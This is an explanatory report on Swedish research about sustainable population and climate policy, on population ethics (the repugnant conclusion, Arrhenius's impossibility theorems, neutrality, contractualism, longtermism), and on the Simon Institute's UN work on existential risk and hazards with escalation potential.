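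| How the team projected technology | Maximum population with emissions at the 2020 level | Maximum population with land use at the 2020 level |
|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 19.1 billion | 24.6 billion |
| Estimated responses to population and affluence (STIRPAT) | 3.6 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Published forecasts | 28.6 billion | 9.0 billion |

Cutting emissions per unit by 94 per cent instead of 91 per cent therefore allows for 9.5 billion more people. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about technology in 2100 and is not an estimate of a natural limit.

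The climate figures have a worse problem. They assume constant emissions, which Arrhenius and colleagues call unacceptable because the planet would warm by roughly four degrees. Limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require zero carbon emissions around 2040, and the equation gives no maximum population for that target. Emissions per unit of output would have to be zero, so any number of people would be compatible with it. The land-use figures are more useful because keeping land use at its present level is at least a reasonable goal.

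The team leaned towards the lower estimates because STIRPAT is perhaps the most widely accepted of the methods. However, the team's own study of food suggests the opposite. It started from a goal of producing 50 per cent more food by 2100 and worked back to what could achieve it: indoor vertical farms, grains with more efficient photosynthesis, and convincing substitutes for meat and dairy. If farmers and consumers adopted all of these widely and energy were carbon-free, food production could be climate-neutral. The study shows that feeding more people sustainably is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

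Arrhenius and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion on climate policy. A population 10 per cent smaller would do roughly 10 per cent less environmental damage, but population changes too slowly to help much in the coming decades. They give the example of a year without births, which would leave a world of 8.1 billion people with about 140 million fewer babies. They put the difference at 2.5 per cent because they round both totals to the nearest hundred million. Without rounding it is about 1.7 per cent, which strengthens their point. Even if women soon had only one child each on average, the population would stay above six billion until about 2075. Economic growth matters more, as rising consumption has historically caused most environmental damage. Technology can reduce the damage per unit of output, but total damage falls only if this happens faster than the economy grows.

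The researchers disagree about how far the population will eventually decline, but they agree that rapid growth is ending without new policies. Two of them criticize a proposal to give each country a population target based on its farmland, under which China would have to lose more than a billion people while the United States could grow. *Sustainable population in the time of climate change* (2024), a summary by the Global Challenges Foundation, which funded the research, nonetheless lists limiting population growth among the things that require "political innovations". Someone who read only the summary could easily think the researchers had called for population control.

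### Existential risk in Gothenburg and work since 2024

The institute's climate research mostly concerns harm that humanity would survive. In September and October 2017, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg hosted visiting researchers for a programme on existential risk itself. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers, organized it, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was its scientific leader. Chalmers's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity* announced an opening workshop for about 80 people from universities, companies and other organizations. Daily seminars followed. The organizers hoped to find pathways common to several risks, so that a single policy or civil defence measure could protect against more than one.

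The programme's main product was a 2019 special issue of the journal *Foresight*. CSER, the Cambridge centre where one of the editors worked, lists ten papers in *Existential risk to humanity*, including a study of islands as refuges after a global catastrophe. Another paper, on the long-term trajectories of civilization, has 14 authors, including Seth Baum and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report. In *Guest Editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) credit the programme with building a community but do not yet consider the study of existential risk an academic discipline in its own right.

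Sandberg later joined the Institute for Futures Studies, which now has a centre for research on the long-term future. The climate-ethics programme also led to 19 further projects, on subjects including catastrophic climate risk and decisions whose possible outcomes nobody has yet thought of. Research on trust also continues. In *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) measured support for 16 climate policies in four European countries and gave randomly chosen respondents different descriptions of them. This design can provide better evidence about causes than the correlations from 2019.

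### How the research reaches policy

The Netherlands set up a similar body at almost the same time as Sweden but gave it a firmer place in government. The law that established the Scientific Council for Government Policy obliged ministers to respond to its reports within three months, as Andersson and Keizer describe. The Swedish Secretariat depended on its closeness to the prime minister and had no comparable right to a response when it lost that. Institutions that represent people without votes can evidently disappear quite easily. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and discontinued the post after one term.

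The institute now relies on publications, events and personal contacts. The climate-ethics programme held open events with the Climate Policy Council, which evaluates the Swedish government's climate policy, and ran seminars at Stockholm+50, the 2022 UN environmental conference. These events gave officials a chance to hear about the research, but Arrhenius does not name any law or government decision that changed as a result.

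The clearest use in EU politics comes from an advocacy group. The Good Lobby's *How much are we willing to sacrifice to protect future generations' interests* (2024) cites the four-country survey to support its demands for a joint declaration by the EU institutions on the rights of future generations and an assessment of how each new law would affect them. It presents the survey as evidence of growing support for those rights, but the survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show growth, and it did not ask about rights. The survey's main finding also suggests a difficulty for the campaign, since people who distrust their parliament may not believe a declaration either.

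Fairbrother designed the six-country survey with the UN in mind, because the secretary-general had proposed an envoy for future generations ahead of the Summit of the Future. Governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at that summit in September 2024, but there is no evidence that the negotiators used the survey.

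## What the Stockholm philosophers found about the value of future people

The Swedish surveys measured how much people care about later generations. The philosophers in the same climate-ethics programme studied whether it is bad that people who could have lived never do, a question no survey can settle.

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8 billion people and leave about 80 million. If only deaths count, the smaller war is almost as bad as the larger one, and Parfit thought most people would agree. Anyone who thinks the last 80 million deaths make a bigger difference than the first 8 billion has to count the survivors' descendants too, and so needs a theory of how much it matters that those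 descendants never live.

### Total, average and critical-level views

In this hypothetical example, 10 billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 100. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life below zero is bad for them. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but the numbers make it easier to see where theories disagree.

On the total view, the best population is the one with the largest sum of welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a sum of 1 trillion. A population of 1.1 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each has a sum of 1.1 trillion, so it is better, even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2013) quotes his general version in *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of at least ten billion very well-off people, some much larger imaginable population with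 lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit pictured such a life as one of potatoes and Muzak.

The average view avoids this, because an average of 100 beats an average of 1. But adding another 10 billion people with a welfare of 90, which is an excellent life, lowers the average to 95, while adding 100 million people with a welfare of −50 instead lowers it only to 98.5. The average view therefore implies that it is better to add 100 million miserable people than 10 billion happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

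A critical-level view counts adding a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. With a critical level of 10, a life at 100 contributes 90 and a life at 1 contributes −9, so no number of lives at 1 can outweigh the original 10 billion. More than 900 billion lives at 11 still could, though people at 11 are somewhat better off than people at 1. The sadistic conclusion also returns. Adding 10 billion people at 5 contributes −50 billion, whereas adding 500 million people at −50 contributes only −30 billion, so the view implies that it is better to add the people whose lives are bad.

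| View | 10 billion people at 100 | 1.1 trillion people at 1 | 10 billion at 100, then another 10 billion at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Critical level of 10 | 0.9 trillion | −9.9 trillion | 1.8 trillion |

The last column shows how much value is lost if humanity dies out after the first 10 billion people. On the total view, half is lost. On the average view, nothing is lost, as long as the second group would have been exactly as well off as the first. The critical-level view agrees with the total view here, but only because the critical level is low. If it were 110, the second 10 billion people would make the world worse.

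### The non-identity problem

These examples compare groups of different sizes, but a separate difficulty arises even when the number of people stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Repugnant Conclusion* explains it with two women. One is pregnant and can have a treatment that spares her child an illness. The other can have a healthy child only by postponing her pregnancy, and that child will be a different person from the one she would have now. If she doesn't wait, it is hard to say whom she has harmed, because her child will be ill but will have a life worth living, and would never have existed if she had waited.

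Large policies raise the same problem, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. William MacAskill gives the example of fossil-fuel subsidies. If a government keeps them, Alice is born in 2070; if it ends them, Bob is born instead and is happier than Alice would have been. Over a century or two, such a choice could lead to 10 billion people at a wellbeing level of 60 instead of 10 billion different people at 100. None of the people at 60 could complain that the policy had made them worse off.

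In a paper collected by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020) in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations, Vol. 2*, Krister Bykvist examined the natural idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. He pointed out that creating a very unhappy person seems to make the world worse, yet it sounds paradoxical to say that the person would have been better off not existing. Several philosophers have tried to show that existence can be worse for someone than non-existence. Bykvist found none of their attempts convincing and concluded that the idea must be rejected, at least in its usual form.

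Parfit thought the change of identity makes no difference, so the second woman ought to wait, just as the first ought to have the treatment. The simplest principle that supports this answer is to maximize the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living, which leads back to the repugnant conclusion.

### One of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) showed that no theory that ranks populations only by their members' welfare avoids all of these faults, though philosophers had long hoped to find one that did. Any such theory that satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. He later proved several related theorems, and one of the easier ones to follow has four conditions.

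| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, it is the better population. |
| Dominance addition | Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse. |
| Inequality aversion | Take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people are at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level. |
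| Avoiding the repugnant conclusion | At least one population of very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living. |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Start with the 10 billion people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add 1 trillion people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is no worse.
2. Put everyone at 2. The 10 billion lose 99 each, or 990 billion in all, and the trillion gain 1 each, or 1,000 billion. By inequality aversion, the result is at least as good. (If a trillion people are too few for this, the condition guarantees that some larger number is enough.)
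3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By egalitarian dominance, the result is better.

So 1.01 trillion people at 3 are better than 10 billion at 100. The same steps work starting from any population of very well-off people, which contradicts the fourth condition. The proof also assumes that any two populations can be compared and that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

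No theory that makes these two assumptions can satisfy all four conditions, and each familiar theory breaks at least one. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion. The average view breaks dominance addition, since the first step takes the average from 100 to just under 2. So does the view with a critical level of 10, because a trillion people at 1 contribute −9 trillion. Someone who thinks that no number of small improvements can make up for the loss of truly excellent lives will reject the second step. This position is less odd than it sounds, but it allows the excellence of a few people to outweigh any amount of improvement for the badly off.

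Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not end the difficulties either. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaced the fourth condition with one only slightly stronger than avoiding the "very repugnant" conclusion. On the total view, a billion people in torment at −100, together with 1.2 trillion people at 1, are better than the 10 billion at 100, because their total welfare is 1.1 trillion rather than 1 trillion. Many people who can accept the repugnant conclusion will find this much harder to accept. The other conditions are also modest. One requires, roughly, that a slight gain for one person should not outweigh a fall from very high to very low welfare for a sufficiently large number of others.

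### Bykvist's search for the least bad theory

In a later paper in Mosquera and Torpman's volume, Bykvist lists five possible reactions to such theorems: despairing, deciding that the theorems do not matter, dropping a condition, dividing one's confidence between theories and weighing their verdicts, or looking for the theory that comes closest to meeting all the conditions. He thinks dropping a condition would be ideal but notes that philosophers still disagree about which one after decades of work. Weighing the verdicts requires a common scale, and it is hard to see how a total welfare of 1 trillion compares with an average of 100. He therefore explores how close different theories come to meeting all the conditions.

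Bykvist works with a simpler paradox about three populations. In the numbers used here, the small population has 10 billion people at welfare level 100, the mixed one adds a trillion people at level 1, and the large one has 1.01 trillion people at level 2. Three plausible conditions imply that the mixed population is better than the small one, the large better than the mixed, and the small better than the large. These judgements form a cycle, so every consistent ranking violates at least one condition. Bykvist scores each ranking by how many minimal changes separate it from what the conditions require. A ranking gets 1 penalty point for treating two populations as equal when one should be better, and 2 for reversing their order.

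There are 13 possible rankings. Three score 2, seven score 3 and three score 4. The seven that score 3 all treat at least two of the populations as equally good, so the method excludes the view that adding people leaves a population exactly as good as it was. But the total view (large, mixed, small) and the average view (small, large, mixed) are both among the three rankings with the best score. These two views disagree about whether anything is lost when humanity dies out early, so the method does not settle the main dispute about extinction.

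Bykvist suggests breaking the tie by asking how severe and how far-fetched each violation is. An implausible verdict might count less against a theory if it concerns a population so large that it could hardly exist physically. This would probably help the total view, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a severe but far-fetched violation against a mild but realistic one. Bykvist admits that he has not got very far.

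### Whether added lives are neutral

Many people believe that it is good to make existing people happy but neither good nor bad to create happy people. John Broome, another philosopher who wrote for the programme, showed that this intuition of neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose that another 10 billion people could live at a welfare level of either 60 or 80. If adding them is neutral in both cases, and neutral means "equally good", then each outcome is as good as not adding them. The two outcomes must then be equally good, which is false because the same people would be better off at 80. Broome concluded that only one level of welfare can be neutral, which amounts to accepting a critical level.

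Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the populations with and without the added people are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Similarly, someone choosing a holiday may be unable to rank a wilderness trip against a city break, and may still be unable to if the city break comes with a little extra spending money, even though the money makes the city break better. In the same way, adding people at 60 and adding them at 80 can both be incommensurable with adding nobody, while 80 remains better than 60.

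Rabinowicz later saw a further difficulty in claiming that a life at 80 is good for the person who lives it but adds nothing good to the world. According to Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's preface, he therefore explored restricting neutrality to lives that are neither good nor bad for the people who live them. This view is easier to defend, but it removes most of the intuition's appeal for anyone who hoped to treat extinction as neutral, since future people would presumably have good lives.

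Melinda Roberts, an American philosopher, argues that neutrality does not need incommensurability. Her paper appears in a later volume from the programme, *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations, Vol. 5*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2023). On her view, an outcome can be worse than another only if it contains someone who could have been better off in some outcome that people had the power to bring about. Suppose that parents can have a child with a wellbeing of 50, the same child with a wellbeing of 60, or a different child with a wellbeing of 90. Having the child at 50 can be worse than the other options, because that child could have had 60. Having the child at 60 is as good as having the one at 90, and as good as having no child, because the child at 60 could not have been better off.

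This view keeps transitivity, and Roberts can use it to compare any two outcomes. It also avoids the puzzle of how adding nobody could be incommensurable both with adding people at 80 and with adding them at 60. Since adding them at 80 is much better, one would expect adding nobody to be clearly distinguishable from at least one of these options. But the view also implies that 10 billion people at 100 and 10 billion different people at 60 are equally good outcomes if these are the only options and neither group could be made better off. Roberts accepts this kind of result, but most people would probably not accept it as a guide to climate policy.

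### The joint statement on the repugnant conclusion

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and others tried to reduce the repugnant conclusion's influence on population ethics in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt ethics as a whole, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. Four signatories had posts at the Institute for Futures Studies. Arrhenius and Bykvist did not sign.

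The signatories gave different reasons, and some reject each other's. One reason is that people cannot picture a trillion lives or grasp how small benefits add up, and may wrongly imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Some read the impossibility theorems as an argument for the repugnant conclusion, because the steps that lead to it are plausible. Others hold that the huge population could never exist, so a theory that implies the conclusion may still be a sensible guide to every real decision. Parfit himself wrote late in life that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

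Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced the statement on an effective-altruism forum, where some readers complained that it offered opinions more than arguments and put social pressure on people who disagreed. One pointed out that nobody had asked how many equally prominent philosophers held the opposite view. Spears answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that economists and climate researchers often publish jointly in this way.

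The critics are right that 29 signatures do not make the conclusion more plausible, and most of the reasons had appeared in print before. But the point about practice is useful for existential risk, because the repugnant conclusion compares a vast population whose lives are barely worth living with a smaller one whose lives are excellent, whereas extinction usually means losing both. A government can value a future in which people live well without choosing between 10 billion people at welfare level 100 and a trillion at level 1.

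### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is a theory of what people owe each other rather than of which outcomes are better. It holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of how it would affect them personally, and they cannot add their complaints together, so a thousand people's headaches never outweigh one person's death.

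Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a political philosopher who also wrote for the programme, has argued that because people who never exist have no complaints, extinction wrongs only people who do exist, for example by killing them early or filling their last years with dread. By this reasoning, a generation that freely chose to have no children, and did not suffer from it, would wrong nobody by being the last.

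Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argue that the dead would have a complaint against the last generation. Earlier generations fought for democracy and built railways and sewers, partly for the benefit of later ones. Kaczmarek and Beard compare this to a case in which Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice, and they argue that the last generation would wrong its ancestors in the same way.

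Finneron-Burns objected that wasting a gift betrays no trust unless the giver and recipient had an agreement. If someone gives the neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they renovate the kitchen instead, they have not betrayed anyone. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in Campbell and Torpman's volume that the neighbours do betray a trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice. This reply keeps the principle but weakens it, because if a new kitchen can outweigh the duty, people who would rather spend their money on themselves than on preventing extinction might also have a good enough excuse.

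Finneron-Burns also objected that the argument assumes, without proving, that bringing people into existence can benefit them. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but consider it widely shared. Many people alive today would never have been born if a nuclear war had broken out during the Cold War, and they are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped prevent one during a false alarm. This shows that people think of their own existence as a benefit once they have it. That is enough for the argument, because it defends a duty to past people, and future benefits only affect how worthwhile those people's sacrifices were.

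A paper by Emil Andersson, Arrhenius and Tim Campbell in the same volume weakens the theory behind Finneron-Burns's case, though it is not about extinction and was not written as a reply. They ask contractualists to choose between creating 10 billion people at welfare level 100 and creating 10 billion different people at level 1. It seems obviously wrong to create the people at level 1, yet none of them could complain, because they would otherwise not exist.

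The philosopher Rahul Kumar has proposed fixing this by attaching complaints to positions such as "future child" instead of to particular people. Someone who fills the position with a welfare of 1 can then complain that its occupant could have had 100. This works when the two populations are the same size. But if the choice is between one person at −51 and 10 billion people at −50, and the largest complaint decides, then creating the 10 billion suffering people is right, because each suffers slightly less than the one person would. Averaging the welfare within a position gives the same absurd answer, and adding it up brings back the repugnant conclusion.

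A contractualist can reply, in a move Scanlon has considered, that the theory covers only what people owe each other and that bad outcomes matter for other reasons. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell object that those other reasons would also apply to ordinary cases and could let many tiny benefits outweigh one large one, which contractualism was supposed to prevent. The objection is serious for Scanlon's theory, but the reply would allow extinction to be a terrible outcome even if Finneron-Burns is right that it would wrong no future person.

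### Longtermism without the total view

Critics of longtermism often use neutrality against it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in 2022 that if extra lives do not make the world better, the longtermists' arithmetic rests on a mistake. On the total view, if humanity could last another 10,000 generations, each of 10 billion people with a welfare level of 100, their welfare would add up to 10,000 trillion. Cutting the chance of losing it all by one in a million would then be worth 10 billion, as much as raising the welfare of 10 billion people alive now from 100 to 101.

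Katie Steele, of the Australian National University and the Stockholm institute, replies to Setiya in Campbell and Torpman's volume. Neutrality is irrelevant to some of the threats that worry longtermists, such as a tyranny lasting thousands of years, because they would change how well future people live without changing how many there are. For extinction, Steele uses a version of neutrality in which adding good lives is incommensurable with not adding them, while populations of the same size are ranked by average wellbeing.

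Under this version, added lives can cancel out losses. If another 10 billion people at 1 are added to the 10 billion at 100, neutrality implies that the result is not worse. In a third population, the original 10 billion are at 80 and the other 10 billion are at 60. The average is 70 rather than 50.5, so this population is better than the second and cannot be worse than the first, even though the original people have each lost 20. Neutrality therefore gives no reason against a large sacrifice today if many more people will live as a result.

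Adding people can also cancel out a gain. Suppose the original people's wellbeing rises from 100 to 110 and 10 billion others are added at 50. This population, with an average of 80, is worse than one with the original people at 100 and the others at 200. By neutrality, that second population is not better than the starting point, so the first is not better either, even though everyone seems to benefit. Steele applies this to Parfit's three outcomes and finds that world peace may not be better than a war that kills everyone, because peace also brings extra people whose existence cancels out the benefit to those alive now.

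Few people who like neutrality will accept that, and Steele considers it a serious problem. One can avoid the worst cases by treating only lives barely above zero as neutral, but then adding good lives counts as an improvement, and the view comes close to the total view. Steele's results depend on one version of neutrality, and a defender might find a better one. Johann Frick, for example, accepts neutrality but argues that humanity, including its history and traditions, has a value of its own, which gives people a reason to preserve it.

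Steele shows that neutrality permits sacrifices to prevent extinction, but acknowledges that it does not require them. Longtermists usually claim that there is a strong reason to make such sacrifices, so the argument supports them less than it first appears to. Setiya is wrong if he thinks neutrality makes the long-run future irrelevant, but a government that accepts neutrality can still decline to pay for additional future people without doing anything wrong.

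Steele thinks the factual assumptions matter more than the moral theory. The one-in-a-million reduction is worth 10 billion only if the effort lowers the risk. If it is just as likely to raise the risk by the same amount, its expected value is zero, even on the total view. Steele also describes a middle course, such as building better institutions, which would help people who are bound to exist and might make humanity slightly more likely to survive. This can be the best option on the total view if more direct attempts to prevent extinction are unreliable.

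### What a policymaker can conclude

The disagreements are narrower in practice than in theory. All the main views discussed here, except the version of neutrality that Steele criticizes, leave a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because 8 billion living people would die. A measure that reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million of them on average, which might justify its cost even without longtermism. In Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's volume, Arrhenius and two colleagues similarly argue that the unsolved problems of population ethics may not justify scepticism about climate policy.

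The theories differ on measures that protect future generations more than people alive today. A stockpile of vaccines and a remote shelter for 10,000 people might both reduce the risk that a pandemic ends humanity. The stockpile could save billions of living people, so almost any theory supports it. The shelter would save at most 10,000, and on a neutral view its value is roughly the value of those lives. On the total view it could be worth far more than the stockpile if the 10,000 were likely to rebuild civilization, because all later generations would depend on them. A government can pay for the stockpile without choosing between the theories, but how much it should spend on the shelter depends on which theory is right.

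## The Simon Institute and the case for advising diplomats

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer launched the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021, without waiting for philosophers to settle how much future people matter. They thought that officials already had more information than they could use. They named the institute after Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and attention.

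### Why the UN, and why not more papers

The case for working internationally starts from an economic argument. A country that lowers the risk of a pandemic pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, so each government does less than would be best for everyone. Seifert and Stauffer added that some of the largest risks, such as nuclear war, arise between countries, and that national security concerns limit what anyone can achieve at the national level.

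This supports cooperation between governments but not necessarily through the UN, since two governments can negotiate directly. The founders argued for the UN in particular because it offers neutral ground and its norms and standards influence national and regional policy. They also had a practical reason, because they had lived in Geneva since 2014 and built up contacts there.

The founders chose to advise people rather than publish more papers because they see policymaking as a long argument in which agreement emerges gradually. Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge already supplied information about catastrophic risks. The institute would help "policy networks", the officials, diplomats, academics, campaigners and lobbyists who shape a decision, to use it. The founders cited research, mostly on the United States, in which an advocacy campaign's budget did not predict its success but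 the advocate's contacts and knowledge of institutions did. That is encouraging for a small institute, but advocates may also gain contacts because they succeed, and a method that works on Congress may not work on delegates who take instructions from their governments.

### The harms they wanted to avoid

The founders' main worry about public campaigns was that politicians under pressure do whatever looks best at that moment. They believed a campaign helps only once someone has worked out a good proposal that needs only public pressure, and in 2021 they thought longtermists had few such proposals. They also expected an alarmist newcomer to quickly lose credibility with diplomats. They therefore worked with small groups, attached their training to the projects of established bodies such as the UN's training institute, and made no policy recommendations of their own.

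A reader of their announcement pointed out that they had left out a middle course of making specific recommendations privately to a few key officials. The reader also suggested that climate campaigns and civil-rights marches had created political opportunities that insiders could not have, and that waiting might be the bigger mistake if a disaster were close. Seifert and Stauffer agreed that private advocacy was compatible with their plans. They replied that established organizations do not listen to a new one until it has lasted a while, and that they expected to have most of their impact 5 to 20 years later. This timetable looks slow for AI, on which the institute has concentrated since 2023.

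### Lessons from the first year

In its first-year report, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (2022) admitted that policymakers understood probabilities less well than it had expected. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so many current ones seemed dangerous. Talk of extinction put off officials who wanted to focus on progress, while others thought the proposed solutions relied on a technological utopia. Each UN body also has its own vocabulary, such as that of security, development or human rights, so the institute had to present the same risk differently to each, which could confuse people who heard more than one version. COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine made the work easier because everyone could imagine something similar but worse.

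The institute also reassessed the harm it might do. It could confuse important concepts, put off allies, direct their efforts to things that matter little, or discourage other groups by dominating the field. People with experience of international policy told the institute that its work was not particularly risky, while people who knew the UN less well were more worried. The experienced group probably judged better, but they may have missed some of the harm because diplomats who lose interest in a subject seldom explain why.

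### What the training contains and how the institute judges it

The institute's early training focused more on how to make decisions about extreme risks than on which decisions to make. In a three-hour pandemic exercise, participants respond to an outbreak of an engineered pathogen and learn how institutions would have to manage it. A two-day online workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge brought together about 15 researchers and 15 people who work on disarmament or disaster policy, so that each group could learn what the other needed. The institute also interviewed 28 policy actors to prepare training on existential risk for a UN forum in July 2021, but because of the pandemic it had to replace a two-hour workshop there with a talk on using evidence in decisions.

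The pandemic exercise was hard to run because few diplomats can spare three hours and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The institute decided to bring it to diplomats' missions and training programmes instead.

Seifert and Stauffer had named five signs of success in advance and asked their board to decide by mid-March 2023 whether the institute had succeeded. The first-year report contains some evidence on each.

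| Expected sign | Evidence after one year |
|---|---|
| Policymakers use the institute's tools | Invitations from UN bodies and a project with the Swiss government, but no example of a tool in use |
| Policymakers understand catastrophic risks better | 80 people rated an event on information overload 4 or 5 out of 5; two international organizations wanted to learn more |
| Longtermists understand international policymaking better | Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge credited the institute with useful contacts and advice |
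| People improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls and a few examples of changed plans |
| Research passes peer review | One paper accepted, two rejected |

The evidence is weakest on the two signs that matter most, because high ratings show that people enjoyed an event, not that they learned anything. The institute also held a dinner for senior diplomats and biosecurity researchers during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. The dinner cost at most $7,000, and a grant-maker said they would have valued it at about $50,000. But the grant-maker was a longtermist who funds biosecurity work, so the figure mainly reflects what the researchers gained. The institute calls its estimates of impact educated guesses. It could learn more by asking diplomats the same questions before a course and six months later, and comparing their answers with those of diplomats who applied but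 didn't get a place.

### The Sendai Framework and its midterm review

The workshop with the Cambridge centre led to the institute's work on disasters. Afterwards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, told the institute that they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. UNDRR oversees the Sendai Framework, the voluntary 2015 disaster plan.

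The framework has four priorities: understanding disaster risk, governing it better, investing in reducing it, and preparing for response and recovery. Its seven targets for 2030 include fewer deaths, smaller economic losses and less damage to critical infrastructure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023), the framework also widened the field beyond natural hazards to man-made ones, including technological and biological hazards. This gave the institute a reason to raise engineered pathogens and AI with officials who had mostly dealt with floods and earthquakes.

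The midterm review of 2022 and 2023 was meant to assess progress without renegotiating the framework. Governments submitted voluntary reports, other organizations contributed studies, and the UN General Assembly's *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) summarized the results. Governments then negotiated a political declaration for a meeting in New York in May 2023. The declaration was not binding, but governments could use it to tell UNDRR and national disaster agencies which risks deserved more attention until 2030, and its wording could be reused in the next agreement.

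### The study on rapid technological change

Stauffer and others wrote *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page UNDRR study for the review. They argued that a global worst-case scenario is becoming more likely, mainly because of technology, especially biotechnology and AI. In the past, the risks of new technologies were often small compared with the benefits. They think this is no longer true, because technology now changes faster than governments can respond and can do harm through side effects, accidents and misuse.

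They also argued that existential risk and technological hazards already fall within the Sendai Framework. If so, governments could act without negotiating a new agreement. They are clearly right about technological hazards, which the framework names. Existential risk fits less directly, but the framework does cover large, infrequent disasters. The claim about risks and benefits is harder to establish because it depends on how one weighs an unlikely catastrophe against likely benefits such as new vaccines.

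### Hazards with escalation potential

UNDRR, the science council, the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute published their joint report in September 2023. Stauffer and colleagues define a hazard with escalation potential as one that could grow into a global or existential catastrophe given the right exposure and vulnerability. They started with a UN list of 302 hazards, asked experts which could escalate, and used 254 responses. A hazard's score was the share of yes answers among all yes and no answers. International armed conflict scored 100 per cent, with 26 yeses and no noes, while flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 yeses and 39 noes. The report covers the ten hazards with the highest agreement.

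| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radiation; infrastructure disruption; hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

Agreement about a hazard does not establish how severe it is, and some entries look out of place. The report's passage on algal blooms describes dead fish, poisoned shellfish and economic losses, but does not explain how these could kill a tenth of humanity. Asteroids, which the report mentions as a possible direct cause of extinction, did not make the top ten. Respondents also pointed out that the UN list lacked climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues consider both to be forces that make other hazards worse, for example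 when AI helps someone design a pathogen. They also consider AI an existential risk in itself.

A large volcanic eruption is the clearest example of how escalation works. An eruption of magnitude 7 or more throws gases high into the atmosphere, where they combine with water to form fine particles that reflect sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall decreases, and ocean and air currents change, with the worst effects in the northern hemisphere. This can last a decade or more. Harvests fail, and Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people would soon have less to eat. They put the chance of such an eruption at one in six per century, or about 14 per cent over an 80-year life.

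A fall in food supply would be a global catastrophe by the report's definition only if it killed about 800 million people, which is 28 per cent of the people affected on the highest estimate and 80 per cent on the lowest. The last eruption of this size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year but killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

The effects of a volcanic winter would depend largely on how governments respond. In 2010 Russia banned grain exports after a drought, and if several large exporters did the same during a volcanic winter, importing countries could starve while others still had food to sell. An agreement to keep exports open would be a "circuit breaker", a term Stauffer and colleagues use for an action that stops a disaster from growing. They note that no international fund is devoted to preparing for extreme eruptions.

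They also list ten features that dangerous hazards tend to share, such as rapid growth, effects that spread from one sector to another, the ability to overwhelm emergency services, and damage to trust between countries. They hope that institutions designed around these features would also cope with hazards nobody has foreseen. Not every feature applies to every hazard, since an eruption does not grow exponentially and has no technological origin, but the list helps to identify weaknesses. The World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognize the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people, and the same delay would have done far more harm with a faster-spreading disease.

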